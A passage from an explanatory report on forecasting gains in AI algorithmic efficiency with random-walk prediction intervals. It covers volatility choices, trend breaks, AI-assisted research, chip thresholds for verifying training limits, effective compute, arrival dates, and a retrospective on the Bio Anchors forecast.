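As a rough comparison, MIRI forecasts a 20-fold catch-up gain over one year, with an 80% range of 2-fold to 200-fold. For that rate and a two-year record, the random walk gives an 80% interval of 4-fold to 100-fold with the power law's K, and 0.7-fold to 560-fold with the straight line's K. MIRI's range is wider than the first interval and narrower than the second.

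### Which choice matters most

The next table starts from the training forecast with K = 0.52 and changes one input at a time. The starting estimate moves the centre of the interval, and the other inputs change its width.

| Change from the baseline | Central forecast | 90% interval after three years | Half-width in logarithms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline: 8-month halving, m = 11, θ = 0.63, K = 0.52 | 23× | 2.8× to 190× | 2.10 |
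| K = 0.81 | 23× | 0.9× to 600× | 3.28 |
| K = 1.03, the ratio for DNA sequencing | 23× | 0.4× to 1,500× | 4.17 |
| θ = 0.25 | 23× | 3.4× to 150× | 1.91 |
| θ = 0 | 23× | 4.3× to 120× | 1.67 |
| m = 5 | 23× | 2.2× to 230× | 2.32 |
| Gain of 2.1× a year (Gundlach and colleagues) | 9× | 1.1× to 76× | 2.10 |
| 6.1-month halving (Ho and colleagues, corrected data) | 60× | 7× to 490× | 2.10 |
| Gain of 6× a year (*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*) | 216× | 26× to 1,800× | 2.10 |

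The starting estimate can change the result more than anything else. The central forecast differs 23-fold between a gain of 2.1 times a year and one of 6 times, but much of that gap arises because the two rates are defined differently. A forecaster who wants to know how much compute will match a given score on next-word prediction doesn't need a rate measured on a broad capability scale, so deciding what to forecast first rules out most of the alternatives. The remaining gap is closer to the difference between the preprint's 8 months and the corrected 6.1 months, which changes the central forecast by a factor of 2.6.

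Once the definition is fixed, K affects the interval most. The half-width is proportional to K, so raising K from 0.52 to 0.81 makes the interval 56% wider on a logarithmic scale and triples its upper end. Autocorrelation has the next largest effect. Leaving it out narrows the half-width by about a fifth, and using 0.63 instead of 0.25 for θ changes the half-width by about a tenth. Record length matters least in this comparison.

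That ranking for record length depends on borrowing K. Estimating K from the record would bring back the Student's t distribution, and going from eleven changes to three would raise the multiplier from 1.81 to 2.92, without counting any change in K or in the error in the rate. The ranking also applies to short horizons. For a forecast three years ahead, a five-year record is long enough that future shocks contribute most of the variance. For a forecast of inference prices two years ahead from a three-year record, the error in the past rate contributes nearly half of the variance.

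Refining the record length or θ therefore helps little for training. Better evidence on K would help more, for example yearly measurements of the compute needed on a fixed set of benchmarks, made with the same procedure each time. Ten yearly values, giving nine changes, would still leave K uncertain by a factor of about 1.4 to 1.9 either way, but they would usually distinguish a K of 0.5 from one of 1.0.

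### What a forecaster should quote

For training, a forecaster can quote a 23-fold gain over three years with a 90% interval of 3-fold to 190-fold, if they also give the wider interval of 1-fold to 600-fold and explain that the two differ because they assume different volatility. Quoting only the narrower interval would imply that AI progress is as steady as progress in transistors was, and there is no evidence for that yet.

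For uses that require a single range, weighting each value of K equally gives a 90% interval for the gain of 1.5-fold to 350-fold and a 50% interval of 8-fold to 65-fold. The 50% interval is often more informative for planning because it doesn't depend on the tails, where the model is least reliable. Including the statistical error in Ho and colleagues' preprint would widen the 90% interval to about 1-fold to 480-fold.

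The central figure should be the median. Farmer and Lafond forecast median costs because the median, unlike the mean, does not depend on the volatility. Here the median gain is 23-fold, while the mean is 51-fold with K = 0.52 and 165-fold with K = 0.81. A forecaster who simulates thousands of futures and averages the gains would report a figure that rises with the uncertainty. Averaging the compute needed would have the opposite effect and make progress look slower than the median.

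For inference, the forecast worth quoting is for one year ahead. The price of a capability that has just become typical would fall about 13-fold, with a 90% interval of 2-fold to 80-fold, assuming the lowest defensible volatility. A capability level that models reached two years ago should have a separate forecast, a fall of about 5-fold with an interval of 1.3-fold to 17-fold. A forecast for two or three years ahead should give only the direction and the lower end of the interval, and explain that three years of price data do not support an upper end.

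## Checking whether AI differs from the tested technologies

The width of the prediction interval for AI training comes from forecast errors for 53 other technologies, so the interval is right only if forecasts for AI miss about as often and by about as much. AI might differ for five reasons. A break in the trend, or AI systems speeding up their own development, would mostly push outcomes above the interval, while a slowdown in research inputs or a physical limit would push them below it. Changing benchmarks add error in both directions.

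### Trend breaks

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for a break in the trends of four measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR's time horizons, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and WeirdML, a set of coding problems that allows five attempts and no outside tools. It fitted eight curves to each, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date. One of the eight used separate straight lines for reasoning models and all other models.

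The researchers compared the curves by hindcasting with expanding-window cross-validation. They fitted each curve to only the earliest models (at least four or five), predicted the later ones, and recorded the typical error over the next six months. Then they added one model to the fitting set and repeated the process.

The pair of lines forecast best overall on three of the measures, with progress two to three times faster along the reasoning line. Several other upward-bending curves forecast nearly as well, so the researchers could not determine the new rate precisely. On WeirdML a single straight line forecast best, though there was only about a year of data from before reasoning models. The three measures on which progress sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically and developers have concentrated their training.

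Using data to September 2026, Epoch AI estimates that the best non-reasoning models gained 6 points a year on the Capabilities Index, and the best reasoning models 14. The reasoning trend has held up so far. When fitted to models released up to June 2026, it predicts 166 for mid-September, which matches the score Epoch AI reports for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra that month. Extending the non-reasoning trend gives about 145.

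A gain on the index is not the same as a gain in training efficiency. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates that each rise of 1 in the natural log of training compute adds about 6.5 points, so the extra 20 points are equivalent to a further 22-fold increase in compute. A forecaster in September 2024 who used the 8-month halving time would have expected an 8-fold efficiency gain in two years, with an upper end of 39-fold if the volatility K is 0.52 or 93-fold if it is 0.81. If better efficiency produced all of the extra points, the actual gain was about 170-fold, which is above both upper ends. A gain at least that large would happen about one time in 50 with K = 0.81 and less than one time in 1,000 with K = 0.52.

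Efficiency probably didn't produce all of the extra points. Reasoning models use more compute on each answer, and developers greatly expanded reinforcement learning in the same months. If efficiency accounts for half of the extra points, the gain was 37-fold, just inside the narrower interval. But Anson Ho noted in February 2026 that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which suggests the improvement came from efficiency.

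The tested technologies had breaks too, and the measured errors already include their effect. Farmer and Lafond concluded that these breaks were not large or common enough to make forecasting fail. This is reassuring about ordinary breaks, but less so if reasoning models are closer to a new technology. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) warns that fitted cost curves are likely to fail when the technology itself changes substantially. The 2024 break is a good reason to prefer the wider interval, with K = 0.81.

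### Testing an efficiency record for a break

A forecaster can run the same kind of comparison on an efficiency record. The simplest version compares two forecasts that start from the latest observed value, one using the average rate over the whole record and the other using the average rate over the last two years. Suppose the logarithm of compute falls by 0.9, 1.5, 0.6, 1.3 and 0.9, as in the earlier invented record, and then by 2.2 and 2.4.

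| Yearly changes used | Forecast from the whole record | Forecast from the last two years | Actual change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 1.08 | 0.95 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 1.04 | 1.10 | 2.2 |
| 6 | 1.23 | 1.55 | 2.4 |

The root-mean-square error is 0.96 for forecasts based on the whole record and 0.80 for those based on the last two years. The recent average had the smaller error in every round, but if the two methods were equally good, this would still happen about one time in eight. Neither method predicted the jump, so comparing them can only detect a break after it has happened.

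To test whether the recent average could have won by chance, the forecaster can simulate thousands of random walks with a constant rate and the borrowed volatility, run the same contest on each, and count how often the recent average wins by at least as much. Epoch AI's researchers also checked whether dropping a single observation changed the winner, and they prepared the data in four ways because a burst of releases can look like faster progress. Both checks suit efficiency records, where one model's release date can change the figure for a whole year.

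A quicker test compares the average of the earlier yearly changes with the average of the recent ones. For eleven yearly changes followed by two more, with θ = 0.63, the difference between the averages has a standard deviation of 0.92 × K. At 90% confidence, chance alone could produce a difference of up to 0.79 if K is 0.52, or 1.23 if K is 0.81. If the earlier average was 2.8 times a year, the average for the two recent years would have to exceed about 6 times a year for the lower K, or 10 for the higher, to suggest a break.

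MIRI's lower figure of 16-fold a year for 2023 to 2025 passes both thresholds, so a lucky two years probably doesn't explain the gap between it and Ho and colleagues' rate. The remaining possible explanations are a real speed-up, the difference between catch-up progress and average progress, and noise in MIRI's slopes.

### Changing yardsticks

Progress in electricity generation is relatively easy to measure because a kilowatt-hour is the same in every decade. Even so, Farmer and Lafond note that cleaner and safer generation has raised prices, which makes them harder to compare across decades.

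Benchmarks last only a few years, because once the best models answer nearly every question, the score can't show further gains and researchers move to a harder test. In the February 2026 Epoch AI essay, Ho says this is part of the reason estimates of pre-training progress have such wide error bars, which run from 1.1 to 300 times a year.

Researchers link old and new tests through the models that took both. For the mathematics index in Epoch AI's study, they assumed that

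probability of a correct answer = 1/(1 + e^(−a × (ability − b)))

where b is a question's difficulty and a is how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. Estimating all three quantities together puts every model on one scale, but with some error. On the Capabilities Index, GPT-4's score is 126 with a 90% interval of 121 to 130, a range that covers about a year and a half of progress at the rate of the time.

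Suppose a forecaster has to change benchmarks once during a three-year forecast, and the link between the two has a standard error of 0.5 in logarithms, a factor of 1.6. With K = 0.52, the half-width grows only from 2.10 to 2.26. Bias is the bigger danger, because developers tune models for popular tests and contaminated questions inflate newer models' scores, so measured gains may overstate real ones. Ho thinks the effect is modest, because models generalise to some extent.

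A fixed benchmark avoids the linking problem. In the NanoGPT speedrun, contestants train a small language model to a set loss on a set text collection, using the same eight chips. The time has fallen from 45 minutes to about 95 seconds, according to *Aster* (2026), which describes an AI system that set a record. But few people need a model that small, and a narrow measure can miss most of what developers improve. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* estimates an efficiency gain of only 1.6 times a year with training data and model size held fixed, while Ho's guess for all sources is 10 times a year.

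The tested technologies had this problem too, but their price series mostly understated progress, whereas a benchmark that developers train for is more likely to overstate it.

### Growth in research inputs

Researchers find efficiency gains by running experiments, and AI companies have quickly expanded their staff and computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that staff at leading companies grew 2- to 3-fold a year from 2023 to 2025 and that the world's AI chip capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year. In 2024, OpenAI used about 90% of its research and development compute for experiments and the rest for final training runs.

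They measure the return to research as the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Efficiency and effort have each grown about 3-fold a year, so the return is about 1. If it stays there and the logarithmic growth rates of staff and compute halve, the improvement rate falls from 1.04 to 0.52 and the three-year gain from 23-fold to about 5-fold. If only compute slows, and staff account for a third of research effort, the gain is 8-fold. Both results lie inside the interval, but well below its centre. Whitfill and colleagues use a stricter model in which only experimental compute counts and efficiency growth adjusts to slower compute growth within months.

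Some slowdown within three years is likely. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure bill reached almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and is growing 4-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Three more years at that pace would bring it to about $2.5 trillion a year. Cheaper chips would soften a slowdown in spending, but longer construction times would make it worse. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* assumes that each tenfold increase in a company's compute adds a year to the time it takes to build more.

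The evidence on how much experiments matter is mixed. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) used data on four companies from 2014 to 2024 to estimate whether staff can replace compute. The two were substitutes in one version of the model and strong complements in the other. According to Ho's essay, Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, found that many ideas look good at small scale and fail at large scale, so testing them takes a lot of compute. The benefits that Gundlach and colleagues found to grow with training scale would also grow more slowly if training runs stopped growing.

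Choosing better experiments could make up for some missing compute. In *TasteVal* (2026), AI models and human experts chose experiments for the same research tasks. On four of the tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 consistently did better than the experts at a lower total cost, counting chip time as well as AI fees or salaries.

Other technologies also depended on growing inputs, and their forecast errors include the effects of slowdowns. However, AI's research inputs have grown about 3-fold a year, compared with about 1.4-fold for cumulative solar production, so they have much further to slow. A forecaster who expects compute growth to halve should lower the central forecast to about 8-fold rather than rely on the interval to cover the change.

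### AI systems doing AI research

AI systems now do some of the work that makes AI more efficient. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that this is already speeding up the company's development, though AI can't yet design its own successor without people. Between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, the lines of code each Anthropic engineer merged per day rose roughly 8-fold. At OpenAI, the median researcher's daily spending on AI rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August, according to a company chart reproduced by Willison (2026). Lines of code and spending are both loose measures of research progress.

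Cunningham and colleagues asked how strong the feedback must be for progress to accelerate without more staff or compute. Their condition is

return to research × rise in research effort per index point × index points per unit of log efficiency > 1

With a return of 1, and with 6.5 index points, each point on the Capabilities Index must raise research effort by about 15%. Anthropic's staff reported a 4-fold productivity gain after models had advanced 16 points, or about 9% a point (ln 4/16). Cunningham and colleagues think the 4-fold figure is very likely too high. The 1.4- to 2-fold gain in a METR survey would give 2% to 4% a point.

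Like the forecast, the 15% threshold depends on the uncertain rate of efficiency growth. If efficiency improves 10-fold a year, as Ho guesses, and research effort still grows 3-fold, the return to research is 2.1 and the threshold drops to about 7%, which is below the 9% estimate.

Below the threshold, a lucky year makes the remaining ideas harder to find, so growth is a little slower afterwards and part of the shock fades. Above it, a lucky year makes the next year faster, so shocks grow over time and the random walk's intervals would be far too narrow on the upper side.

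Bottlenecks could keep progress below the threshold or stop an acceleration after it starts. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that two teams doing the same research produce little more than one. Extra AI researchers help only if they can divide the work, and some experiments must wait for the results of others. If the tools for dividing work improve as fast as the number of researchers grows, an acceleration happens as standard models predict. If the tools improve more slowly, the acceleration takes longer, and at the slowest rate automation may raise the growth rate only once.

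*Infrathon* (2026) provides some evidence from a benchmark on which AI agents optimise the software that runs AI models. It tested GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, comparing one long run with the best of two or four shorter independent runs that used the same total chip-hours. The long run won 9 of 12 comparisons, including all four on whole systems. For small components, the best of four short runs did slightly better on average than the long run. The short runs did not share results, so coordinated agents might lose less from splitting the chip-hours.

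Tasks that only people can do are another bottleneck. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), if AI can do a share α of research tasks and people must do the rest, then even with unlimited compute

research capacity ≤ L/(1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))

where L is the human workforce and σ, which is below 1, measures how easily one task can replace another. With σ = 0.5, automating half the tasks raises capacity to at most 4 times that of people alone, and automating 90% raises it to at most 100 times. In a similar model, Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* finds that unlimited AI researchers could speed up software progress to about 30 times its current pace. Even a tenth of that speed-up, kept up for three years, would give a 12,000-fold gain, so these limits would not keep efficiency inside the interval.

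AI's direct contributions have often been small. By February 2026, three AI systems had improved the NanoGPT speedrun record, by 0.9%, 1.3% and 1.6%. More capable models have appeared since. METR (2026), in a note on the Cunningham study by two of its researchers, finds that the evidence for each proposed bottleneck is not overwhelming and does not rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

Engineers have long used computers to design better chips, so feedback is not unique to AI, and transistors have one of the steadiest records among the 53 technologies. But chip designers never had computers that could propose and run most of the experiments themselves, so past forecast errors are a poor guide to this risk.

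### Physical and informational ceilings

Nobody knows the minimum compute needed to reach a given score. If the three-year forecast of a 23-fold gain applied to the NanoGPT speedrun, the same eight chips would finish in about four seconds. That may be possible, but recent gains of about 1% at a time suggest contestants are running out of easy improvements on this target.

Cunningham and colleagues describe two ways one part of the software can limit the rest. Some components have little room to improve. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient. Progress can also be uneven across steps that all need compute. If two steps use equal amounts of compute and AI cuts one of them tenfold, total compute falls only 1.8-fold, and eliminating that step entirely would only halve the total. They expect such limits to produce growth spurts, in which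 efficiency rises quickly and then stalls.

Limits on improvement can only lower a forecast. The tested technologies had limits too, and their costs tended to fall slightly more slowly than forecast at long horizons. AI improves so much faster that a limit could show up well within a three-year forecast. Each score has its own limit, and the compute needed to match a recent score has more room to fall than the compute needed to match AlexNet's accuracy.

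### When to widen, shift or abandon the interval

The table gives tests that a forecaster can repeat each year, starting from the training forecast of 23-fold with K = 0.52.

| Sign in the data | What to do |
| --- | --- |
| In two of the last three years, the yearly gain was outside 1.2-fold to 6.9-fold | Widen, using K = 0.81 |
| The best models answer nearly every question on the benchmark | Widen for the linking error, and follow a harder score |
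| The last two years beat the 6- or 10-fold threshold on the same yardstick | Shift to the recent rate, and count only the years since the break as the record |
| The yearly gain shrinks three times in a row | Shift down |
| Growth in research compute halves | Shift the centre to between 5-fold and 8-fold |
| Efficiency speeds up while staff and compute grow no faster | Abandon the upper end |

With K = 0.52, the first sign would appear by chance about 3% of the time. Four yearly gains can occur in 24 possible orders, only one of which has three successive declines, so that pattern would appear by chance about 4% of the time. If restarting the record after a break leaves only two yearly changes, the 90% range for three years widens from a factor of 8 either way to a factor of 15.

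A 90% interval leaves only a 5% chance of outcomes above its upper end, and some forecasters already give acceleration a higher chance than that. In a 2025 METR study, the median superforecaster gave an 8% chance, and the median expert 20%, that growth in effective compute would triple by 2029. Ho gives roughly a 15% chance of a 100,000-fold software gain in a single year if AI automates AI research. If a forecaster gives acceleration a 10% chance, and every accelerated outcome is above the ordinary range, the 95th percentile is the median of the accelerated outcomes. The upper end then depends on a guess about the size of the acceleration, not on the 53 technologies. The lower end stays usable, because acceleration only adds outcomes above it.

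## Putting the interval into a larger AI forecast

Most people who forecast algorithmic efficiency do so to work out something else, such as a limit on training runs, an estimate of effective compute or a date for some future capability. Using a range instead of a single rate changes all three results substantially. Two years ahead, a cautious regulator should set the chip threshold about five times lower. For arrival dates, the range extends much further past the single-rate estimate than before it.

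### Chip thresholds

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, ask how countries could check that others are obeying a limit on large training runs. Assuming efficiency improves about 3× a year, they estimate that a model needing 10,000 H100s (a type of Nvidia AI chip) in 2022 would need about 1,000 in 2024.

The 8-month halving time gives nearly the same figure, 10,000 × e^(−2.08), or about 1,250 chips. With eleven yearly changes and K = 0.52, the 90% range is about 250 to 6,000 chips. With K = 0.81, it is about 110 to 14,600 chips, which includes the possibility of no progress. If a treaty had set its threshold at 1,000 chips based on the point forecast, there would have been about a 40% chance that fewer than 1,000 chips were enough by 2024.

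A regulator who wants a 95% chance of still catching the run has to use the low end of the range, which falls quickly as the time between reviews grows.

| Time until the next review | Chips needed, central forecast | Threshold with a 5% chance of missing the run, K = 0.52 | The same, K = 0.81 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 year | 3,500 | 1,450 | 880 |
| 2 years | 1,250 | 260 | 110 |
| 3 years | 440 | 54 | 17 |

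After three years the safe threshold is 54 chips, or about seven eight-chip servers, which is too few for any inspector to find. Yearly reviews keep the threshold above a thousand chips because each review replaces a forecast with a measurement. Someone has to make that measurement, for example by training a model to the old score with the latest methods, and it would miss methods that developers keep secret.

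Splitting up a run makes the problem worse. Scher and Thiergart expect developers to be able to train one model across many sites, so that 20 data centers with 5,000 chips each could do the work of one with 100,000. They estimate that 5,000 H100s draw about 6 megawatts, similar to 5,500 American homes, and doubt that power use would reveal a hidden site of that size. At the same rate, 260 chips use less power than 300 homes.

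Low thresholds also have drawbacks. If efficiency improves slowly and the run still needs 6,000 chips, a threshold of 260 covers clusters as small as 1/23 of the size needed, and some of them will belong to hospitals, universities or armed forces. A threshold stated in training operations also covers more models each year as developers scale up. Epoch AI projects that tens to hundreds of models will exceed 10^26 operations by 2030.

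The calculation applies to a fixed capability. Scher and Thiergart note that if a treaty covers only the most capable models of the day, it may be enough to watch whoever has the most compute, since better algorithms help them too. The efficiency forecast then matters much less.

### Effective compute

To forecast effective compute, add the yearly growth of training compute (c, in logarithms) to the improvement rate:

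logarithm of the gain in effective compute = τ × (c + g)

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown 5× a year since 2020, so c is 1.61. At that rate, compute grows 125-fold over three years. Combined with a 23-fold gain in efficiency, the total increase is about 2,800-fold.

Epoch AI's 90% interval of 4× to 6× for the compute trend is a confidence interval for the past average and doesn't include future shocks. It is much narrower than the published intervals for efficiency, which makes efficiency seem to cause nearly all the uncertainty. The next table shows how much this comparison depends on treating compute and efficiency alike. Errors are standard deviations in logarithms, three years ahead, and the two errors are assumed to be independent.

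| Treatment | Error from compute | Error from efficiency | Efficiency's share of the variance | 90% range for the gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Confidence interval for both | 0.37 | 0.82 | 83% | 640× to 12,000× |
| Confidence interval for compute, random walk for efficiency | 0.37 | 1.28 | 92% | 320× to 25,000× |
| Random walk for both, K = 0.52 | 1.37 | 1.28 | 46% | 130× to 62,000× |

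The last row uses six yearly changes for compute and assumes that compute is as volatile as efficiency. This assumption is a placeholder, because Epoch AI publishes only an average for compute. If compute is half as volatile as efficiency, efficiency's share of the variance goes back up to 78%. So efficiency probably supplies most of the variance, but by a smaller margin than the published intervals suggest.

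Compute growth is probably volatile. Epoch AI reports that the computing power of newly sold AI chips grew roughly 6-fold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since. An Epoch AI projection for the largest training run of 2025 had a median of 8 × 10^25 operations and a range of 2 × 10^25 to 1.4 × 10^26. The largest run Epoch AI now lists, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 operations. That is well above the top of the range and 6 times the median, an error of 1.8 in natural logarithms.

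Short records also make growth in compute hard to estimate. In a 2024 update, Epoch AI found that the training compute of notable models grew 4.1× a year from 2010 to 2024, with a 90% interval of 3.7× to 4.6×. For the period since February 2022, the estimate was similar, at 4.4×, but the interval was 1.5× to 11.8×.

Growth in training compute may also slow soon. Epoch AI estimates that training runs have been getting 1.4× longer each year and that runs of more than about nine months stop making economic sense, a limit that developers would reach around 2027. If nothing replaced the contribution from longer runs, training compute would grow about 3.6× a year instead of 5×.

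The errors in the two terms are also correlated. If efficiency depends on experimental compute, as Whitfill and colleagues assume, a chip shortage would slow both terms, and their errors would add up instead of partly cancelling. With a correlation of 0.5, the range in the last row widens to between 65× and 124,000×. Efficiency depends less on experimental compute in an extended version of their model that includes staff.

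Some errors in compute and efficiency growth cancel. Researchers often estimate efficiency as the progress that compute can't explain, so if they overstate past compute growth by 0.2 a year, they understate efficiency growth by the same amount and get the total right. Within a single year, more of one can also mean less of the other, because chips used for a final training run are not available for experiments. A forecaster who needs only the total can extrapolate a capability measure directly, modeling it as a random walk, without dividing progress between compute and efficiency.

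### Arrival dates

Timeline models use a rate of progress to forecast a date. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (December 2025), a detailed example, multiplies software efficiency by training compute to get effective compute, which it uses to extrapolate METR's time horizons. Its first milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI that could replace all the programmers at a leading AI project. Efficiency growth in the model depends on staff, experiments and help from AI itself.

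Without the feedback, the arithmetic is a division. If a milestone needs effective compute to grow by a factor whose logarithm is L, then

years to wait = L / (c + g)

The rate is in the denominator, so overestimating it shifts the date by a different amount than underestimating it by the same margin. Suppose a milestone needs 100,000 times today's effective compute, so that L, the natural log of that multiple, is 11.5, and suppose the combined rate is 2.65.

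| Error in the combined yearly rate | Wait if progress is faster | Wait if progress is slower |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4.3 years | 4.3 years |
| 0.5 | 3.7 years | 5.4 years |
| 1.0 | 3.2 years | 7.0 years |
| 2.0 | 2.5 years | 17.7 years |

The random walk for both terms gives a 90% half-width of about 1.0 a year over three years. An error of that size would bring the milestone forward by just over a year or delay it by nearly three. As with gains, the median date is a better summary than the average, which a few slow scenarios can dominate.

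Published forecasts have this skew toward later dates. Eli Lifland, one of the model's developers, gave a 10th percentile of mid-2027, a median of mid-2032 and a 90th percentile of 2085. The 10th percentile is 5 years before the median, and the 90th is more than 50 years after it. Lifland added time for possible mistakes in the model and for data shortages, so not all of this spread comes from the efficiency rate.

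Changing the assumed growth rate alone can move the median by years. With Daniel Kokotajlo's parameters and a plain exponential trend in time horizons, the *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* gives a median of 2034 for the Automated Coder, but 2030 with a doubling time of about four months, which is closer to the recent trend. Changes to the model can matter as much. The December version's median was about 3 to 5 years later than the April version's, and the developers attribute more of that shift to better modeling than to new evidence.

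A slowdown in compute growth pushes the late end of the interval later, and it delays distant milestones most. Using OpenAI's spending projections, Whitfill and colleagues find that AI able to complete month-long tasks half the time would arrive in 2033, instead of the 2029 implied by the old trend. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. But research done by AI systems would bring the early end closer.

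### The Bio Anchors forecast

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report, usually called Bio Anchors, forecast when developers could afford to train "transformative" AI, meaning AI with at least the impact of the Industrial Revolution. Cotra used comparisons with the human brain and with evolution to estimate how much compute the training would take with 2020 algorithms, then projected how fast more efficient algorithms, cheaper chips and higher spending would make it affordable. According to a summary by Epoch AI, the model gave about an 8% chance before 2030 and 47% before 2050, and Cotra chose 2050 as the median.

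Cotra assumed that efficiency would double every two to three years. Her main source was Hernandez and Brown's study of six image classifiers, in which the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 16 months. She also used a second-hand summary of Grace's 2013 study of six other fields, with halving times of 13 to 36 months. She deliberately slowed the rate because researchers can optimize directly for a narrow benchmark but not for a transformative model that nobody has trained. She wrote that she had spent less time on efficiency than on any other part of her forecasting model.

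Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, February 2026) revisited Cotra's forecast. Cotra assumed that efficiency would improve about 1.3× a year, but the rate in Epoch AI's later data was 3×. Effective compute was forecast to grow 3.6× a year but grew 10.7×. Measured in logarithms, efficiency accounts for about three-quarters of that gap. At constant rates, underestimating effective compute growth this much makes any forecast wait 1.85 times too long, so 30 years from 2020 becomes about 16. This correction is rough because Cotra capped the trends. When John Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into Tom Davidson's 2023 successor to the model, the forecast date moved from the 2040s to 2030.

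Nobody can check yet whether the forecast date is right. Alexander based his conclusion that 2050 was too late on the inputs and on current forecasts that could also be wrong.

A random walk would not have covered the efficiency outcome. From the image-classifier record as it stood, with g = 0.52 and seven yearly changes, the central forecast for five years ahead is a 13-fold gain. The 90% interval is 1.9-fold to 98-fold with the power law's K of 0.32, and 1.0-fold to 178-fold with the straight line's 0.42. The outcome of 3× a year compounds to 243-fold over five years, which is above both intervals, at about the 99th percentile of the first forecast and the 97th of the second. The random walk is still much better than a fixed 1.3× a year, which gives 3.7-fold with no range around it.

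Cotra's forecast probably missed because it relied on good data about image classifiers rather than language models, and had little to do with unlucky shocks after 2020. Image classifiers were improving at 1.7× a year, while language models were already improving at nearly 3×. Alexander's explanation is that matching AlexNet was an easy task with few gains left, while frontier AI still had a lot of room to improve. An interval fitted to one series doesn't account for the chance that the forecast should have used a different series.

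Hernandez and Brown's paper did contain a warning in its translation comparison, which implied that the training compute needed halved every 6 months, a 1,000-fold gain over five years. Giving that forecast and the image-classifier forecast equal weight would have put the actual outcome near the 65th percentile. Equal weighting is easy to recommend in hindsight, and the translation figure came from just two systems three years apart. But a forecaster who finds two rates that differ this much should include both in the forecast.

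Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, had criticized the model as overconfident because it treated efficiency and chip prices as single fixed values. A reader in the comments at Astral Codex Ten suspected that social pressure may have fixed the answer in advance, and that a higher efficiency rate would just have led to changes elsewhere. Alexander replied that only one study of efficiency was available, and that rounding its figure up would still have given a date far too late. The reader pointed out that Cotra's later update shortened the timeline through several other changes, so the model did have room for adjustment. Publishing the unadjusted forecast next to the final one lets readers see that kind of adjustment, which error bars can't protect against.

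### Checking someone else's extrapolation

1. Compare what the record holds fixed with what the forecast needs. If they differ, look for a second record and see how far apart the rates are.
2. Count the years, not the models. With fewer than four yearly changes, the volatility should come from other technologies or a longer record.
3. Find out whether the range is for the past average or for a future value. If it would shrink to nothing given an endless record, it leaves out future shocks.
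4. Compare the ranges for one year and three years. On a logarithmic scale, the three-year range should be at least 1.7 times as wide.
5. Work out the volatility that the range implies. For a three-year 90% range based on eleven years of data, divide the upper end by the lower end, take the natural logarithm and divide by 8.1. A range of 10× to 50× gives 0.2, far steadier than the 0.52 used for training.
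6. Check that compute, spending and chip prices get the same treatment as efficiency, and that the forecaster says how their errors are related.
7. Be suspicious of an arrival date with equal margins on both sides.
8. Ask for the central rate before and after any adjustment by judgment, with the reason for the change.
9. Look for a prediction that could fail within a year or two, on a named benchmark. MIRI's forecast of a 20-fold catch-up gain by September 2026 is a good model.
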